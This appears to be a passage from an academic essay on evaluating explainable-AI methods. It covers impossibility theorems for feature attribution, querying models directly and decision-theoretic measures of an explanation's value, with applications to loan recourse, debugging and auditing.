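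Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, come close to this view. They measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

### Whether every explanation serves a task

Most explanations serve a task. A fraud analyst wants to stop fraud, and a refused applicant wants a loan. But Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model can itself be the goal. Guo and colleagues can treat some of these cases as decisions too, because their approach needs only a checkable fact and a person who is uncertain about it, such as a scientist who wonders whether a model relies on a particular gene. It doesn't help a scientist who is exploring a model without a definite question yet.

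Some explanations are also owed to people who will not act on them. A US lender must give a rejected applicant accurate reasons even if she never intends to apply again, and a test that measured her later success would show no benefit from the notice.

### A theorem about good properties and bad guesses

Experiments had already suggested that good property scores do not guarantee success on a task. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients share.

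They consider a user who sees the attribution for one input and wants to know how the model behaves nearby. For example, would a slightly higher value of feature j raise the output or lower it? They treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model belongs to a set F₀, in which the output rises. The alternative is that it belongs to F₁, in which the output falls. The user follows some rule h, where h(φ) is the probability that she rejects the null hypothesis after seeing the attribution φ. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

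specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(φ) over all models in F₀

sensitivity = lowest value of h(φ) over all models in F₁

A perfect rule scores 1 on both measures. For any rule that ignores the attribution, the two scores add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin scores 1/2 on both, and always rejecting scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

The theorem covers every attribution method with these two properties:

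- Summation to the output, where the baseline output is an average if the baseline contains several inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

It also needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the nearby behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Then, for every rule h,

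specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

So no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

Two models with a single feature t show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be t = 2:

f(t) = max(0, t − 1)

g(t) = min(t, 3 − t)

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method whose attributions sum to the output gives t an attribution of 1 in both. But raising t to 2.5 raises f to 1.5 and lowers g to 0.5. If the user rejects "rising" with probability p when she sees a 1, her specificity is at most 1 − p because of f and her sensitivity is at most p because of g, so the two can't add up to more than 1. Linearity extends the example to more features, since adding the same function of a second feature to both models leaves the attribution to t unchanged. The harder part of the proof shows that such a pair exists for every question about nearby behaviour.

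The reverse can happen too. The model t − 1 equals f wherever t is at least 1, but it returns −1 at the baseline, so t gets an attribution of 2 instead of 1.

The gradient distinguishes f from g because it is 1 for f and −1 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to that feature. Yet gradient attributions do not sum to the output, and they are discontinuous in ReLU networks. Requiring attributions to sum to the output hurts performance on this task because it ties them to a baseline that may be far from the input.

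People do use attributions in a way the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. A Shapley value of zero doesn't imply this in general.

### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so a single pair of models can make a rule do badly, even if such models are rare. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result. For models of the form atⁿ − t, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the attribution at t = 1 has the wrong sign for the slope in 25% to 50% of models. This is right when the feature averages zero over the baseline, but not for every baseline they allow. With n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.8, the signs differ in only about 2% of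 models.

They also ran experiments on eight data sets, with ten neural networks for each. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients almost always performed close to chance, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding the features to which it was sensitive. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to chance.

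Part of the failure on direction may come from how the researchers read the attributions. They predicted more readily that increasing a feature would raise the output when its attribution was higher. For the model 2a + b, if a averages zero and an applicant has a = −1, the SHAP attribution for a is −2, even though increasing a raises the score. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline, as before, corrects this for a linear model but not for f and g, which both get 1/2.

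The theorem doesn't apply to a user who knows that the model is linear, and it doesn't cover gradients or LIME. It also doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates the quantity it measures.

Collecting more explanations would not necessarily help. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* found single explanations uninformative without assumptions about the model, and it proves the same for any finite number of gradients, SHAP values or ordinary counterfactuals. But a gradient becomes informative if the user knows that it is stable around the input. Continuity can therefore supply the missing information, but it would no longer be tested if task tests replaced property tests. Sampling a few nearby points gives evidence of this stability but does not guarantee it.

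### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler way to answer a definite question, which is to run the model on many nearby inputs. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Their test draws n random points in that range. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

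1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. Reaching 90% for ten features that can all change together takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* applies the same idea to loan applications. A feature's score is the share of the possible changes to it that would get the applicant accepted. In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none, and the model would accept her with two or none, so the number of loans scores 2/3. The model would also accept her if she found a guarantor, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

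The score still leaves something out. If the lender told her only to reduce her loans and she cut them from three to one, the model would reject her application again.

Direct querying supports the replacement argument in one respect, since it works only after someone has stated the task precisely. But it also shows that a test for a specific task doesn't need human participants.

### When success is hard to measure

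Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't state the whole problem formally. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a person's idea of fairness may be too abstract to program. If researchers could score every goal, they could often test the model itself without using explanations. The goals are therefore likely to be hardest to measure directly in the cases where people most need explanations.

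Even clear success at a task may not show that an explanation was true. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or accept the AI's answer more often.

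Using random highlights is defensible if the only aim is to catch fake reviews, but not if a moderator tells a customer that the highlighted words are why the system rejected her review. A faithfulness test would detect the random heatmaps without any participants. A user study can detect them too, but only if it includes a random control, as the second fraud experiment did.

### What property tests are still good for

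Property tests are quick enough to repeat after every change to a method. Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to run their full auditing test for each design decision, even with an AI auditor. While developing their tools, they instead ran quick checks on 12 of their 56 models to see whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Because informative output did not always help the auditor, such checks can rule out bad designs but may not identify the best one.

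Researchers can also use property tests before choosing a user. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats properties as a link between methods and contexts: if researchers know which properties a context requires, they can look for methods that have them before paying for a user study. A heart patient and a loan applicant both need a short list with no false positives, because they will act on whatever it contains. A scientist studying proteins may accept false positives, since she can weed them out herself, but she can't accept a list that misses a real discovery.

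Whether task tests can replace property tests depends on knowing which properties a context requires. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate a proxy with people before relying on it. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the measured performance in each cell. Statistical analysis could then reveal which features of tasks and methods matter. They guessed that these would include time pressure and the user's expertise. Filling in the table would be expensive because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

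Most metrics do not meet this condition, because they correlate only weakly with people's performance and ratings. A metric that meets it may later stop doing so. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied ten systems from a public question-answering leaderboard, which also required each system to select the sentences that supported its answer. The leaderboard scored systems by comparing their answers and selected sentences with ones that people had marked as correct. These scores correlated poorly with users' ratings of quality, and became less informative the more researchers used them as targets.

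Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition works better for conciseness metrics than for faithfulness metrics. If people do almost as well with random heatmaps as with LIME, a faithfulness metric that predicted their performance would have to score random heatmaps almost as highly as LIME. It seems better to validate faithfulness metrics on models whose workings researchers already know.

### Properties as hypotheses

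Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep automated metrics but treat the value of each property as a hypothesis about a particular task. Researchers would test, for example, whether more stable explanations help auditors find more faults, rather than assume that stability is good. If stability does help, a stability metric can stand in for some later experiments with auditors. Moshkovitz and colleagues want such metrics to complement experiments with people, not replace them. They also regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases, though perhaps not when a user only has to decide whether to rely on one output.

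This is a sensible compromise, but the experiments would be hard to interpret because changing one property alone is difficult. For example, SmoothGrad is more continuous than the gradient, but it also describes an averaged version of the model. If auditors did better with SmoothGrad, either difference could be the reason.

### Correctness that depends on the purpose

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think the field has been developing methods in the wrong order. They would first find out what users need to know, then define formally what a correct answer would be, and then design a method. Next, they would analyze the method theoretically and test it on data with known answers. They would work on robustness last, to improve methods that already give correct answers.

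Their main example is a feature that helps a model although it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a medical reading r equals the severity of a disease minus a background level b that has nothing to do with the disease. The best model is r + b, which recovers the severity exactly. Its gradient gives both features a weight of 1. Deletion-based faithfulness metrics rate this explanation highly, because removing b makes the predictions worse. But a doctor who concluded from the explanation that b was linked to the disease would be wrong.

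Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that a method should give importance only to features statistically associated with the true outcome. They consider this necessary for diagnosing models, for scientific discovery and for choosing interventions. The requirement is convincing for discovery but too strict for some kinds of diagnosis. A developer deleting unused inputs must keep b, so a method that gave it no importance would mislead her. They also say that a developer may want to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve developers, physicians and regulators at once.

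### Putting a value on an explanation

Guo and colleagues describe a task by the possible actions, the unknown facts, how likely each fact is, and a score for each combination of action and fact. In their medical example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. Suppose a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5 either way. If 40% of patients have the disease and the physician knows nothing else, she does best by never performing a biopsy, which scores 0.5. If the patients' data show who has the disease, an ideal decision-maker scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average.

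Guo and colleagues use such numbers to define three values:

- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the data, here 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.
- The human-complementary value is the part that people's own decisions do not already capture. If the physician scores 0.62 alone, and nobody could do better by seeing only her decisions, it is 0.08.
- The behavioural value is the measured effect of showing people the explanation. If their average score rises from 0.62 to 0.64, it is 0.02, or a quarter of what was available.

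Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. All such explanations therefore have the same theoretic value, and they can help only because people do not make full use of the information they have.

These calculations can show that an experiment has little chance of finding a benefit. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, most of the explanations contained almost no information that wasn't already reflected in their own decisions. The measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Researchers could have learned this in advance from a small pilot study without explanations.

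The proof doesn't apply to every audit. When an auditor must identify which of two models made a prediction, the same input and prediction can come with different explanations, so even an ideal auditor can learn from the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this task with two networks, one trained on toxic comments and one not. A language model served as the auditor and saw features from a sparse autoencoder. Its accuracy didn't improve with one feature and rose by 4 percentage points with five, much less than the features made possible.

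The framework also needs data with known answers and an agreed score for each outcome. Random heatmaps have a positive behavioural value under this framework, so it measures whether an explanation helps, not whether the explanation is true.

### Loan recourse, debugging and audit

Consistency, continuity and contrastivity matter to different degrees in different uses. The table assumes that the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, an assumption that needs a separate test in each case.

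| Use | Consistency | Continuity | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan recourse | The same application should get the same advice | Must sometimes give way | Matters most |
| Debugging | Matters most, for repeated runs on one model | Can hide the fault | Useful when the model confuses two classes |
| Audit | Should not depend on the seed or the code | Matters most when a few cases stand for many | Useful for comparing two people |

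For loan recourse, contrastivity matters most because the applicant wants a particular decision, such as a loan at the normal rate. The contrast must also involve changes she can make. In a case from *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, the four features that SHAP ranked highest included age, and none of the four could reverse the refusal if changed alone. Changing either of two other features, one of them monthly income, could reverse it. An explanation method has to give up continuity where similar applicants need to make opposite changes.

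Haufe and colleagues add that a change can raise an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay. The higher score may satisfy her, but the lender would be wrong to treat it as a sign of lower risk.

A developer debugging a model needs to know whether a repair has worked. Suppose she removes the message headers from the newsgroup posts and retrains the classifier, and LIME's weight for "Posting" falls from 0.20 to 0.14. If two runs of LIME on the same classifier can differ by 0.1, she can't tell whether the repair caused the drop. But she should not want explanations to agree across retraining, because they ought to change if the repair worked. She also should not smooth away a sudden change between two similar photographs, because it may be the fault she is looking for. A false explanation usually only wastes her time, since she can edit the data and run the model again.

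An auditor often sees only a few cases and has to judge from them how the model treats everyone else. Moshkovitz and colleagues give regulatory auditing as a use where robustness deserves priority. The result on stable gradients supports this, because a gradient that may change abruptly near a sampled case reveals little about how the model treats similar people. The auditor should measure continuity rather than require it, because an abrupt change may be evidence of unfair treatment. She also needs implementation invariance, because otherwise a company could get a more flattering explanation by rewriting its network without changing any output.

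An explanation that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex doesn't show whether a hiring model discriminates. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the model may use the attribute to cancel its influence on another feature. An auditor can test directly whether the recorded sex affects the output by changing it in each sampled application and running the model again. This test will miss discrimination through other features, such as a gap in employment, but an explanation can suggest which feature to change next.
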